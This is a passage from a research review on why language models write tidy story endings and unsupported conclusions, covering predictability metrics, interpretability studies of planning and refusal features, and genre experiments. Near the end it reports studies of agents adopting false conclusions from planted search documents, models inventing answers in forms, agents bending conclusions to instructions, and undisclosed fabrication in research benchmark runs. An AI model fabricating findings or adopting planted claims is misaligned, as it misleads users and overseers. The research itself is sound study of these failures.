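| Ten leading models (320) | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |

The *New Yorker* stories averaged 3,365 words and the models' stories 1,367. Sui and colleagues show that length doesn't explain why the *New Yorker* stories had the highest late-stage no-rate, but it does affect how much higher their rate was. Among stories of about 1,070 to 1,790 words, the rate was 0.325 for *The New Yorker* and 0.222 for the models. Among stories of about 1,790 to 3,130 words, it was 0.551 and 0.295. Sui and colleagues describe the models as the most predictable group in every length band, but in the shorter of these two bands, the StoryStar stories had a lower no-rate than the models,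 at 0.202.

The mean no-rate also favors long stories because the judging model is given at most the next 2,000 words. Early in a long story, those words don't include the ending, so the model may count a correct prediction as a miss. This cannot affect the late-stage figure, because no story in the test exceeds 5,000 words and the last fifth is therefore at most 1,000.

### Is a predictable ending a closed one?

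One test prompt has a famous actor hide from photographers in a Welsh bookshop, and requires the story to end with "a quiet, ambiguous moment". In Claude Sonnet 4.6's version, the unimpressed owner offers the actor tea in the back room about two thirds of the way through. The story ends with the two of them drinking it, and neither suggests that he leave early. The ending leaves open whether they will see each other again, but the no-rate drops to 0.29 once she has offered the tea.

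Sui and colleagues contrast this with John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", in which a married man walks an attractive guest home. Nothing happens between them either, but the no-rate stays high until they part at her door. Both stories leave something unresolved, but the model's ending is predictable earlier. The metric cannot show whether the model had settled on that ending before writing it.

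Qwen, the language model that makes the predictions, may also guess other models' endings easily because it would have written similar ones, in which case a human reader might find them less predictable. The human validation can't rule this out, because it used only six stories, all written by models. Five humanities scholars rated how well each story held its tension. Their ratings tended to rise with the no-rate (rank correlation 0.66), but with six stories this could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

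Three of the scholars also judged 600 of the predictions. Where two of them agreed, the judging model gave the same verdict 68 percent of the time, while any two scholars agreed 71 percent of the time. In the last third of the stories, the model's agreement with people fell to 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 between people. The model's verdicts are therefore least reliable in the part of the story where the reported gap is largest. Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which let the model accept a prediction with a matching emotional arc but required the scholars to find the specific event.

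### Writing from a plan

Sui and colleagues also tried to make the models' stories less predictable. Their system has a model break down a well-known story, such as Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", into seven scenes and describe the technique used in each. The model then adapts this outline to a new premise, noting what each scene should reveal or withhold, and writes the story from the adapted outline.

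Claude Sonnet 4.6's late-stage no-rate rose from 0.137 to 0.340, closing 43 percent of the gap to *The New Yorker*. The same procedure closed 41 percent of the gap for GPT-5.2 and 26 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the well-known story made no detectable difference, so the plan seems to matter more. But the writing prompt also stressed sustaining tension, which may account for some of the gain.

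These models can write less predictable stories than they do by default, at least by this metric. It is less certain whether human readers would notice. In the small sample that the scholars judged, the planned stories had a slightly higher no-rate than the others with the model's verdicts, but a lower one when Sui and colleagues used the scholars' verdicts instead.

### Stated morals and single plots

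Professional writers have complained about models' endings. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling assistant built with writers, lists "overly moralistic and predictable endings" among the concerns that Chakrabarty and colleagues documented in 2024.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) measured such habits on a large scale. They took 10,272 short stories from Books3, a collection of published books, and had a model infer a writing prompt from each one. Five models then wrote a story from every prompt. To decide what to measure, the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare outlines of 600 stories and propose questions with a fixed set of answers, such as how explicitly a story states its moral. This produced 304 features, which Gemini 3 Flash assessed in each of the 61,608 stories. Two people checked 240 of its answers and mostly agreed with them.

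A classifier that used only the 257 features unrelated to style distinguished human from model stories with an F1 score of 93 percent. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The table shows some of the features that differed most, with the models' figures averaged across all five models.

| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness of themes and morals (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
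| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Continuity of the main chain of causes (1–5) | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Protagonist's choices decide the outcome | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through inner understanding | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Jumps in time (1–5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |

The first two rows relate most closely to closure. A narrator who explains what a grieving character has learned supplies a lesson, much as a postmortem does. The row on inner understanding is harder to interpret. It shows that models more often resolve a story through acceptance than through events, but a story that resolves through events is just as closed. Russell and colleagues add that human writers are more comfortable with ambiguous endings, but they don't report how many stories in each group end unresolved.

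The prompts may have encouraged the models to state a moral. Each prompt had to preserve the original story's "thematic direction", so the models received a description of the theme that the human author never had. Length could also matter, because three of the five models wrote stories about half as long as the human ones on average, which leaves less room for subplots. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote at least as much as the human authors, and a feature was listed only if it separated all five models from people. The classifier also did equally well on stories of matched length.

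The models also differed from one another. Gemini 3 Flash produced the tidiest endings, while GPT-5.4 more often left reconciliations ambiguous and subverted the reader's expectations. In the 100-Endings test, the earlier GPT-5.2 had a late-stage no-rate of 0.329, similar to the amateurs' rate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 0.137. As with the research agents, differences this large are hard to attribute to pretraining data that the models largely share.

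### Protagonists whose stories are over

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured closure itself, but only for protagonists. The researchers collected 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum, had a model write a prompt from each, and used the prompts to generate 4,400 stories with eight models. A classifier then labeled each protagonist on eight two-way traits, such as complex or simple, changing or static, and closed or open. A protagonist is closed if the ending settles all questions about them, and open if their fate, choices or significance remains unclear.

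Most of the human-written protagonists were open, and most of the model-written ones were closed. Brei and colleagues state that closure was the only trait on which the typical protagonist differed, but their printed results also show that human protagonists were mostly stylized (idealized or exaggerated) and model protagonists mostly lifelike. There must be a mistake somewhere, because they also report that models' protagonists were more often stylized than human ones. Their results on closure are consistent throughout, including in the breakdown by genre.

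Comparing majorities doesn't show how large the difference is, since 51 and 49 percent would also produce opposite majorities. The classifier also undercounts closure. On 100 test stories, it labeled 25 percent of the protagonists closed, while human annotators labeled 41 percent closed. If it errs equally often on model and human stories, models still close more stories than people do, but the human writers may have left fewer protagonists open than the result suggests.

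Closure was also the least stable of the eight traits. When Brei and colleagues generated several stories from each prompt, all the stories got the same closure label for only 3 percent of prompts. Classifier errors must account for some of this variation, but it suggests that the models tend to close stories rather than follow a fixed rule. The instruction to write "a complete short story" may have contributed to this tendency. The models were fairly old and mostly small. The best known were GPT-4o mini and three versions of Llama 3.

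### The kitsch argument

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, offer an explanation based on model training. They adopt the philosopher Tomas Kulka's account of kitsch, which says that kitsch depicts a subject that stirs stock emotions, uses a conventional form that people recognize at once, and adds nothing to what they already associate with the subject. They argue that models produce kitsch because next-token prediction favors common forms and emotions, and training on human feedback favors whatever pleases many people. They also argue that models have no artistic intention that could work against these pressures.

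Klinge and colleagues tested whether readers see models' stories as kitsch, starting with ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each to a one-sentence premise and wrote a new story from it. One premise describes a parent's guilt and despair over a loss caused by negligence and addiction. In GPT-4o's story, a father sits drinking two months after his small daughter was killed in the street while he lay in a stupor. At the end he feels "a flicker of resolve" and thinks he might honor her memory by trying to change. The premise mentions no recovery, so the model added the hopeful ending.

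The 101 participants in the main study first chose a definition of kitsch and then compared the stories in each pair. Those who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content rated the model's story kitschier 85 percent of the time, and those who defined it as easy reading did so 71 percent of the time. The figure was only 32 percent among those who took "kitsch" to mean bad art. Whatever their definition, participants tended to enjoy the model's story more, and they chose it in 67 percent of the preference ratings.

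The result supports the claim that GPT-4o's stories are kitsch in the academic sense, but it doesn't test the explanation. GPT-4o has gone through both stages of training, so either could be the cause. The participants also judged whole stories and were not asked about the endings.

### Why would models exceed the human rate?

The first part of the explanation has a gap, because imitation alone should make models end stories neatly only as often as humans do. Next-token training rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs, including the rare ones. If 40 percent of the stories in its training data ended neatly, a perfect predictor that sampled from its own probabilities would write neat endings 40 percent of the time.

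The models may be faithfully imitating a tidier genre than the human stories the researchers compared them with. Their training data probably includes fairy tales, school exercises and plot summaries as well as literary fiction, and a prompt that begins "Write a story about" may resemble a school exercise more than a magazine story. The shorter StoryStar stories fit this explanation, because they were about as predictable as the models' stories. The Reddit stories fit it less well, because their writers were presumably mostly amateurs too but still left more protagonists' fates open than the models did.

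Sampling could also raise the rate of neat endings. In an invented example, 60 percent of stories end openly, in 60 different ways that account for 1 percent each, and 40 percent end neatly, in four ways that account for 10 percent each. A temperature below 1 makes likely choices likelier by raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At 0.7, the setting that Brei and colleagues used for most of their models, the share of neat endings rises from 40 to 64 percent. Real models sample tokens rather than whole endings, but the example shows how neat endings could become the majority just because they resemble each other more than open ones do.

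*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that models' stories resemble each other more than human stories do, and suggests that models converge on a "mean" narrative with scale and post-training. In Russell and colleagues' data, human stories were on average 22 percent farther from their group's center than models' stories were from theirs.

The simpler idea that models exaggerate whatever most human writers do explains only some of the differences. It fits the share of stories without subplots, which is 57 percent for people and 79 percent for models. It does not explain why most protagonists in human stories make morally ambivalent choices while most in model stories do not, or why models also reverse the human majority on closure in the Reddit comparison. Either imitation combined with something like the clustering in the example produces these reversals, or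 they have another cause.

Post-training is the obvious candidate explanation. The participants who defined kitsch as easy reading chose the model's story as more enjoyable about 80 percent of the time when they found it kitschier, and 52 percent of the time when they found the human story kitschier. Developers who train on such preferences would reward kitsch without intending to. Replacing the human raters with a model might not help. On a widely used creative writing benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the leading models' stories an average of 82 out of 100 and the *New Yorker* stories 79.

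More direct evidence requires comparing the same model at different stages of training. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that instruction tuning widened the gap between human and model continuations in at least 18 of 22 comparisons, but the gap was in how surprising the wording was, not in how the stories ended. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares four training stages of one model by having each continue the same human stories.

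## Do models represent an ending before they write it?

A finished story doesn't show whether the model selected the ending at the start or only when it got there. To find out, researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token and passes from one layer to the next.

If genre expectations cause a model to write unsupported conclusions, its activations should contain information about the document's genre, and they should contain information about the ending by the time the model writes it. Changing the genre information in the activations should also change the ending, especially when the evidence is weak.

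A model can write an ending without representing it in advance. In the formula for inferring a genre, the probability of a named cause matters only once the model reaches the place where the cause belongs. A model could write a whole timeline with no trace of the ending in its activations and produce a cause only when it reaches the heading "Root cause". If the model did represent the ending early, the genre would have more influence, because an expected cause could affect which log entries the model includes in the timeline.

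### Probes, steering and features

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For example, they could give a model the logs from a thousand outages, save its activations at the end of each set of logs, and record whether it went on to name a cause. They could then train a probe to predict from the activations whether the model would name one. If the probe does well on new outages, the activations contain information about the ending before the model writes it.

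A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although counting by twos takes no planning. Activations also reflect the text so far, which may already indicate the ending. If some logs mention a memory leak, a probe could predict that the ending will name a cause just by detecting that mention. A probe is also a trained model, so it may compute part of the prediction itself, as Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Internal Planning in Language Models*.

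To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and check whether the output changes. In steering, they push the activations during generation in a chosen direction, such as the one a probe associates with a named cause. In patching, they replace the activations at one position with those from a different prompt.

Researchers also steer with features. A second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations down into components called features. Only a few features are active on any input, and ideally each corresponds to a single concept, such as words that rhyme with "night".

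### Information about the kind of document

Models have internal components whose activity correlates with broad properties of a text. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) examines narrativity, or how much a text resembles a story, in three models. Fables scored 4.54 on average and scientific abstracts 1.61, so a model with information about narrativity could easily tell them apart.

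The selected neurons and features also modestly tracked differences in narrativity within a genre. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median feature had a rank correlation with narrativity of 0.36 among short stories and 0.07 among abstracts, partly because abstracts vary less in narrativity. Narrativity is also not the same as genre. A postmortem, for example, combines a story-like timeline with the headings of a report.

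There is stronger evidence that features control register, the style of language that suits a situation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, asked three small tuned models introspective questions, such as what fascinates them. Each model answered with its own narrow vocabulary. Weakening a single feature reduced this vocabulary to 9 to 40 percent of its normal rate, depending on the model. In Qwen and Llama, strengthening the feature made the vocabulary appear in recipes and explanations of car engines.

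One direction in a model's activations can therefore bring a style of writing into a text where it doesn't belong. A genre prior would have to bring in conclusions that the text doesn't support. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) averages several features for informal language, adds the result to the activations at every generated token, and has fluent speakers score how formal the output is. Researchers could adapt this test by adding a genre feature instead and having raters score whether the conclusion is supported.

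### Why a feature's label is not enough

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that this can mislead. One feature in Qwen3 1.7B was most active on disclaimers in which the model says it is an AI, yet strengthening it to the highest level reduced the rate of these disclaimers from 87.5 percent to zero. At about half that strength, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of the samples were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, weakening a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text remained coherent.

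A label can also miss most of what a feature does. Three features in Qwen labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos" also affect recipes and tire-changing instructions. Weakening any one of them left these texts intact, but weakening all three together replaced much of the content with placeholders. A strict automatic check flagged 7 of 72 texts for this, compared with 6 of 2,400 when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen disturbed the activations equally strongly in random directions.

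A feature active in "Root cause" sections could likewise respond to the heading without affecting whether the model names a cause. Only intervening on the feature can show whether it has that effect.

### What activations reveal about the text to come

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested how much information a model's activations contain about the next paragraph. They saved the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small tuned model, at a paragraph break. One method inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank context and had it generate text. The other used a trained linear map and a separate decoder to turn the activations into text.

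The two methods produced paragraphs about as close to the real one as if the model had seen its first five to ten tokens. They scored 0.43 and 0.55 for similarity, compared with 0.20 for text generated from a blank context and 0.50 for text from a model that saw the first five tokens. The linear map recovered the subject well, with 76 percent of its paragraphs in at least a related field, but only 3 percent shared moderately specific details with the original.

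Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole document from the activations just after the prompt. The recovered outline matched the document's subject at least moderately in 54 percent of cases, but shared even basic details with it in only 24 percent. The match in subject is weak evidence of a plan, because the prompts already listed the topics to cover.

In Gemma 2 9B, information about the next paragraph mostly appeared at the paragraph break. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity of the recovered text to the coming paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. If the same is true of postmortems, little information about the cause would be present until the model reached the heading for it. But these methods read one position at a time, so they would miss a plan spread over many tokens.

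Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that a model's activations for the prompt contain information about its entire response. In one test, a model had to write a story with an animal character, and a probe predicted which of four animals it would choose. In another, the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing one of five answers, and a probe predicted the choice before the model had written any of the explanation. The probes beat chance in both tests, for both base and tuned models.

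The answer at the end of an explanation resembles a conclusion, but the questions tested common sense, so the model may have worked out the answer while processing the question rather than expected it because of the format. Hanna and Ameisen also dispute that a successful probe is evidence of planning. For the choice of animal, accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again just before the model named the animal, so the model doesn't seem to keep the same plan throughout.

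How far ahead the information extends seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed activations into short codes, rather than using trained probes, and measured how much the codes for earlier and later text had in common. The activations before the output contained information beyond the next token when the task required looking ahead, but mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered. They also contained information about correct continuations that the model didn't write. A model that names one cause may therefore have information about other causes, although the study did not test this.

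### Looking ahead in stories

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured lookahead in events rather than tokens. Four open models (24 to 32 billion parameters) each wrote 500 stories in response to "Write a long story". GPT-6 Sol identified 23,355 main events in these stories and labeled whether each event changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world, with more than one label allowed. At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of the events that followed.

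For the next event, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.75 on average precision, a measure on which a perfect ranking scores 1. A baseline using only how common each label was would have scored 0.43 to 0.47. In every model, the probes stayed above this baseline for at least four events, about a third of a typical story.

Much of this information was also available from the text. Jung and colleagues trained similar predictors on a separate model's numerical summaries of the story so far. In all four models, the probes predicted the next event better than these text-only predictors did, but they were not reliably better for any later event. If two characters have just quarreled, a careful reader could predict, without access to the activations, that their relationship will probably change later.

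The researchers then steered OLMo 3.1 32B along a probe's direction for an upcoming change in a relationship. At a fairly high strength, this raised the average share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. Steering along a random direction also lowered the share, but compared with that, the effects of steering either way along the probe's direction were still significant. In a smaller pilot with Gemma 4 31B, strong steering either way lowered the share and often ruined the text, although Gemma's probes were about as accurate as OLMo's.

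The experiment with OLMo shows that researchers can use this direction to change what happens in a story, but not that OLMo relies on it when nobody intervenes. The labels also don't record closure, since a reconciliation and a final separation both count as changes in a relationship. To study endings, the researchers would need a label for whether an event settles a question the story has raised.

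### What rhymes show about planning

Couplets are a simpler test of planning, because the first line determines the sound at the end of the second. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

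Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers activated features for a new word in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which a representation causes the model to write a certain word later, from backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to fit the preceding text to that word. In a postmortem, forward planning would lead the model to name a particular cause, and backward planning would also lead it to write a timeline that points to that cause.

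They tested both in Qwen3 models. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an", because the next word is "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more than 80 percent of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. In couplets, changing the features for the rhyme made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the old line did. The models therefore showed forward planning but little backward planning.

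The features for the planned word mattered mostly when the right article was "an", which is less common than "a". By analogy, a model may need to plan an ending mainly when it departs from convention, for example by leaving the cause of an outage open. This analogy is tentative, because choosing an article is much simpler than concluding a report.

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that probes and interventions can give very different results. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, a probe could identify the coming rhyme at the line break. But when they replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63 percent of samples. The other models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line and made almost no use of the information at the break. In ordinary text, their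 probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did.

Results for smaller models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night" and at the break after the first line of a couplet. It is not active after the second line, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that no intervention at the line break changed the rhyme in small open models, across 8,640 lines. The same interventions did change the rhyme when applied as the model wrote it.

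Current frontier models are much larger than most of these models, and may plan more. Ma and Rui found that information about the rhyme at the line break generally increased with scale, and Hanna and Ameisen found the same for both kinds of planning in their simpler tasks. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning encourages planning, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes, whereas in pretraining it always continues from text that somebody else wrote.

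A model that reasons in writing before it answers can write down its conclusion first and then produce a document that leads to it, so it doesn't need to keep a plan in its activations. Jung and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning off in the two models that had a setting for it. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write an increasingly detailed plan before writing a book. Researchers can then look for the ending in the written plan, although the activations could still affect which ending the model plans.

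### A diagnosis the model has not written

Lindsey and colleagues also found that a conclusion in a model's activations affected its output before the model had written that conclusion. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not mention the condition.

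When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. That symptom fits gallbladder disease, and features for such conditions had also been active. The model had evidently used a diagnosis it had not yet stated, while also representing an alternative. The evidence supported the diagnosis, however, so this was not an unsupported conclusion. To connect the result to genre expectations, researchers would have to give a model symptoms that fit several conditions and test whether presenting them as a case report makes the features for one condition more active.

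### A default that keeps the model from answering

The same investigation gives the most detailed account of how a model declines to answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognize the name, so it apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him. But when they removed the chat format and gave it an unfinished sentence about Batkin ending in "plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball".

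In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features was active. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group directly, so it seems to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model names his sport. The researchers could make the model invent a sport for Batkin by activating the "known answer" features.

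This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

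Part of the mechanism probably comes from pretraining. Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders trained on a base model to find directions for known and unknown entities. Steering the chat version along these directions also changed whether it refused to answer. They suggest that post-training adapted an existing mechanism for recognizing entities.

The account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

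### Could a template suppress it too?

Genre cues might suppress the "can't answer" features the way a familiar name does, though this is conjecture. A postmortem template is familiar from training, and its headings could activate "known answer" features even though the model doesn't know the cause of the outage. The template could also weaken the default itself by making the text look less like a chat and more like a document.

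The two prompts about Batkin make this somewhat more plausible, because the model guessed in one format and declined in the other. But the prompts also differed in wording, and post-training teaches a model to decline when it answers as an assistant. An engineer who pastes a template into a chat is still using the chat format, so the default might remain just as strong.

Recognizing that it has no memory of a person, as with Batkin, may also require different features of the model than recognizing that the logs it was given don't establish the cause of the payment outage. Features for whether a question is answerable may be more relevant to the outage than features for familiar names. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares answerability features with ordinary probes.

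No study appears to have linked a genre feature to an unsupported conclusion. Some research, such as *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), examines activations by the genre of the text, but it doesn't seem to have been extended to unsupported endings. Hanna and Ameisen found features for the end of a line of poetry, which may be the closest thing to a feature for the end of a document. These features cause the model to end the line, but they don't determine whether the poem reaches a resolution.

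However, researchers have reduced fabrication by changing a model's internal representations. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, training Claude Haiku 4.5 to state its principles in added reflections lowered its dishonesty score on a fabrication test from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions that this training had added to its activations raised the score to 0.22. A similar experiment could test the genre account directly by suppressing a feature for postmortems while a model worked from the payment logs, then counting how often it still named a cause.

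## Does changing the document type or the instructions change the conclusion?

Researchers can also test the genre account from a model's output alone, by changing the document type while keeping the evidence the same. No published study appears to have tested conclusions this way. Several similar studies have instead changed the format of the answer, the sources a model reads or the instructions it receives.

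### One outage, four documents

Suppose researchers put the payment service's logs into four unfinished documents: a research paper on software failures, an engineer's lab notebook, a postmortem and an open support ticket. Papers and postmortems usually end with a conclusion, while notebooks and open tickets often don't. Each document has two versions. In one, the logs show only the timeouts and the recovery, which isn't enough to identify a cause. In the other, the logs also show the configuration change at 13:58, a full connection pool and a later test in which undoing the change stopped the timeouts.

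Every prompt includes a statement that nobody has investigated the outage beyond what the logs show, because the word "postmortem" could otherwise be legitimate evidence that somebody already knows the cause. Each ends with the same request to write the last paragraph and state what caused the timeouts. The researchers then count how often the model names a cause in that paragraph.

The request is the same for all four documents, so it can't easily explain a difference between them. But if there is no difference, the model could be following the request, or it could tend not to abstain whatever the situation. To distinguish these two explanations, the researchers repeat the test and ask only for a last paragraph. The table gives invented results for the logs that don't establish a cause.

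| Main reason for naming a cause | Paper | Lab notebook | Postmortem | Open ticket | Average without the request for a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre prior | 85% | 35% | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Obedience | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| General reluctance to abstain | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 75% |

With the fuller logs, all three explanations predict that the model will name the cause nearly every time. The experiment still needs these logs, because a ticket is short and a model might leave the cause out of it even when the evidence is clear. The researchers can correct for this with a subtraction:

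genre effect = (postmortem − ticket, insufficient evidence) − (postmortem − ticket, sufficient evidence)

If the figures with the fuller logs were 97 percent for postmortems and 93 percent for tickets, the genre effect would be (90 − 20) − (97 − 93) = 66 percentage points. A real model would probably show a mixture, such as 90 percent for postmortems and 60 percent for tickets, with both figures falling when the researchers drop the request.

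Even this design can't fully separate the effect of genre from the effect of following instructions, because asking for a postmortem implies asking for a cause, while asking for an open ticket doesn't. Telling the model in every prompt that it may leave the cause open would weaken that implied request, though probably not remove it.

The researchers would also have to keep the file format constant. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) reports that switching a document between formats such as plain text, CSV and JSON can lower the accuracy of automated workflows by up to 56 percent. Sometimes a workflow reached the same decision in every format but cited very different evidence. If the postmortem were a web page and the ticket a JSON record, a difference in the model's conclusions might come from the format rather than the genre.

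Rewriting the evidence for each document could change what it implies. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) avoids this in a different setting by writing up a fixed set of logical constraints as laboratory reports. A tempting but imperfect answer matches what a biologist would expect in one version but not in another, while both versions imply exactly the same constraints. Researchers could likewise fix a list of log events and check that all four documents contain every event and nothing more.

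### Changing the form of the answer

Usman's experiment on answer formats has the most similar structure, because it also includes inputs that contain the evidence. Usman tested prose, required fields, and a form in which every field let the model report that it lacked evidence. The table shows how often models invented a public reaction to the post that had no visible replies.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way to abstain | Form with required fields |
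|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented an answer only when the form left no alternative, as the obedience account predicts. Most of the models in the other group, Sonnet and the open models, invented a reaction whatever the form, which is closer to a general reluctance to abstain. A single explanation may therefore not fit every model.

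Even Sonnet's reluctance depended on the task. A second test used a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed, and Sonnet never invented the customer's mood or words in any of the three formats. Usman suggests that training may discourage models from inventing an individual's words more than from describing a crowd. The form also required a verbatim quote, which could have made the missing evidence more obvious. When the ticket did include a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't simply refusing every ticket out of caution.

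Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment. In prose, this kind of instruction reduced invention from 39 to 4 percent. When the form had required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, although each model had only ten trials. The effect of an instruction therefore depends on the document's format, and a test that varies only one of them could be misleading.

### Changing the genre of the source

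In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the genre of what a model reads rather than what it writes. They tested agents that search for sources and write long reports, using two open-source systems with three models each. For each of 100 research questions, they invented a false conclusion, wrote documents supporting it and added these to the search results. The same false conclusion could appear in a research paper, a blog, a news article or a forum post, each attributed to a highly authoritative institution.

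The agents adopted the false conclusion in 61 percent of their reports when the documents were papers, 53 percent when they were blogs, 44 percent when they were news articles and 37.5 percent when they were forum posts. Without the planted documents, they never reached it. Papers had the largest effect and forum posts the smallest in all six combinations of system and model. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, showed the same order, from 54 percent for papers to 28 percent for forum posts.

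This is good evidence that the apparent type of a document agents read can change their conclusions, but it isn't evidence that they have learned to expect certain endings from certain genres, because they always wrote the same kind of document, a research report. Trusting a paper more than a forum post is also often reasonable. A model wrote each version separately, so the papers may have contained more invented data and methods than the posts, and the agents may have been responding to what looked like better evidence.

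The timing of the documents mattered more than their genre. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 85.5 percent of reports when they received the documents just before writing, compared with 40 to 44 percent when they received them before or during their research.

### Instructions to data analysts

Studies of AI agents that analyze data can also keep the evidence constant. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) varied the model and the framing of the prompt while having AI analysts test the same hypothesis on the same dataset. Each analyst built its own analysis, and the results reproduced much of the disagreement among human teams that analyze the same dataset. Varying the framing can show whether instructions affect the analysis itself or only its interpretation.

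An instruction can change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates much, so an agent can run a sound analysis and still write the conclusion it was told to reach. Telling coding agents what a researcher expects to find has had little effect on their estimates or verdicts. Explicitly telling them to confirm the hypothesis substantially changed Claude Code's interpretations, without a comparable change in its estimates, and had little effect on Codex.

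Agents don't always favor the most impressive finding when nobody asks for one. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an analysis in which Claude looked at about 30 results and declined to lead with the most statistically compelling one because that would have overstated the evidence. The paper found no significant sign that Claude selected results for their significance, even after it disguised the names and dates to make the dataset harder to recognize. It warns that this doesn't show that Claude models resist such selection in general.

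Instructions meant to make models more careful also have mixed effects. A safety instruction made models abstain more often on medical exam questions. But asking for accuracy made most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested generalize more.

### An empty file and a finished report

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) is the most direct test of what an agent does when it cannot honestly finish its task. It contains 33 research scenarios, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct, and describes admitting failure as the only correct response to each. Seven models attempted every scenario with simple tools for running code, handling files and writing a report. They could also quit and explain why the task was impossible.

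Of the 231 runs, 36 (15.6 percent) contained clear misconduct, such as undisclosed fabrication. When Yang and colleagues also count runs whose methods were unsound but not dishonest, the overall problem rate is 34.2 percent. Misconduct occurred with every model, in anywhere from one scenario (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 12 (Kimi 2.5 Pro).

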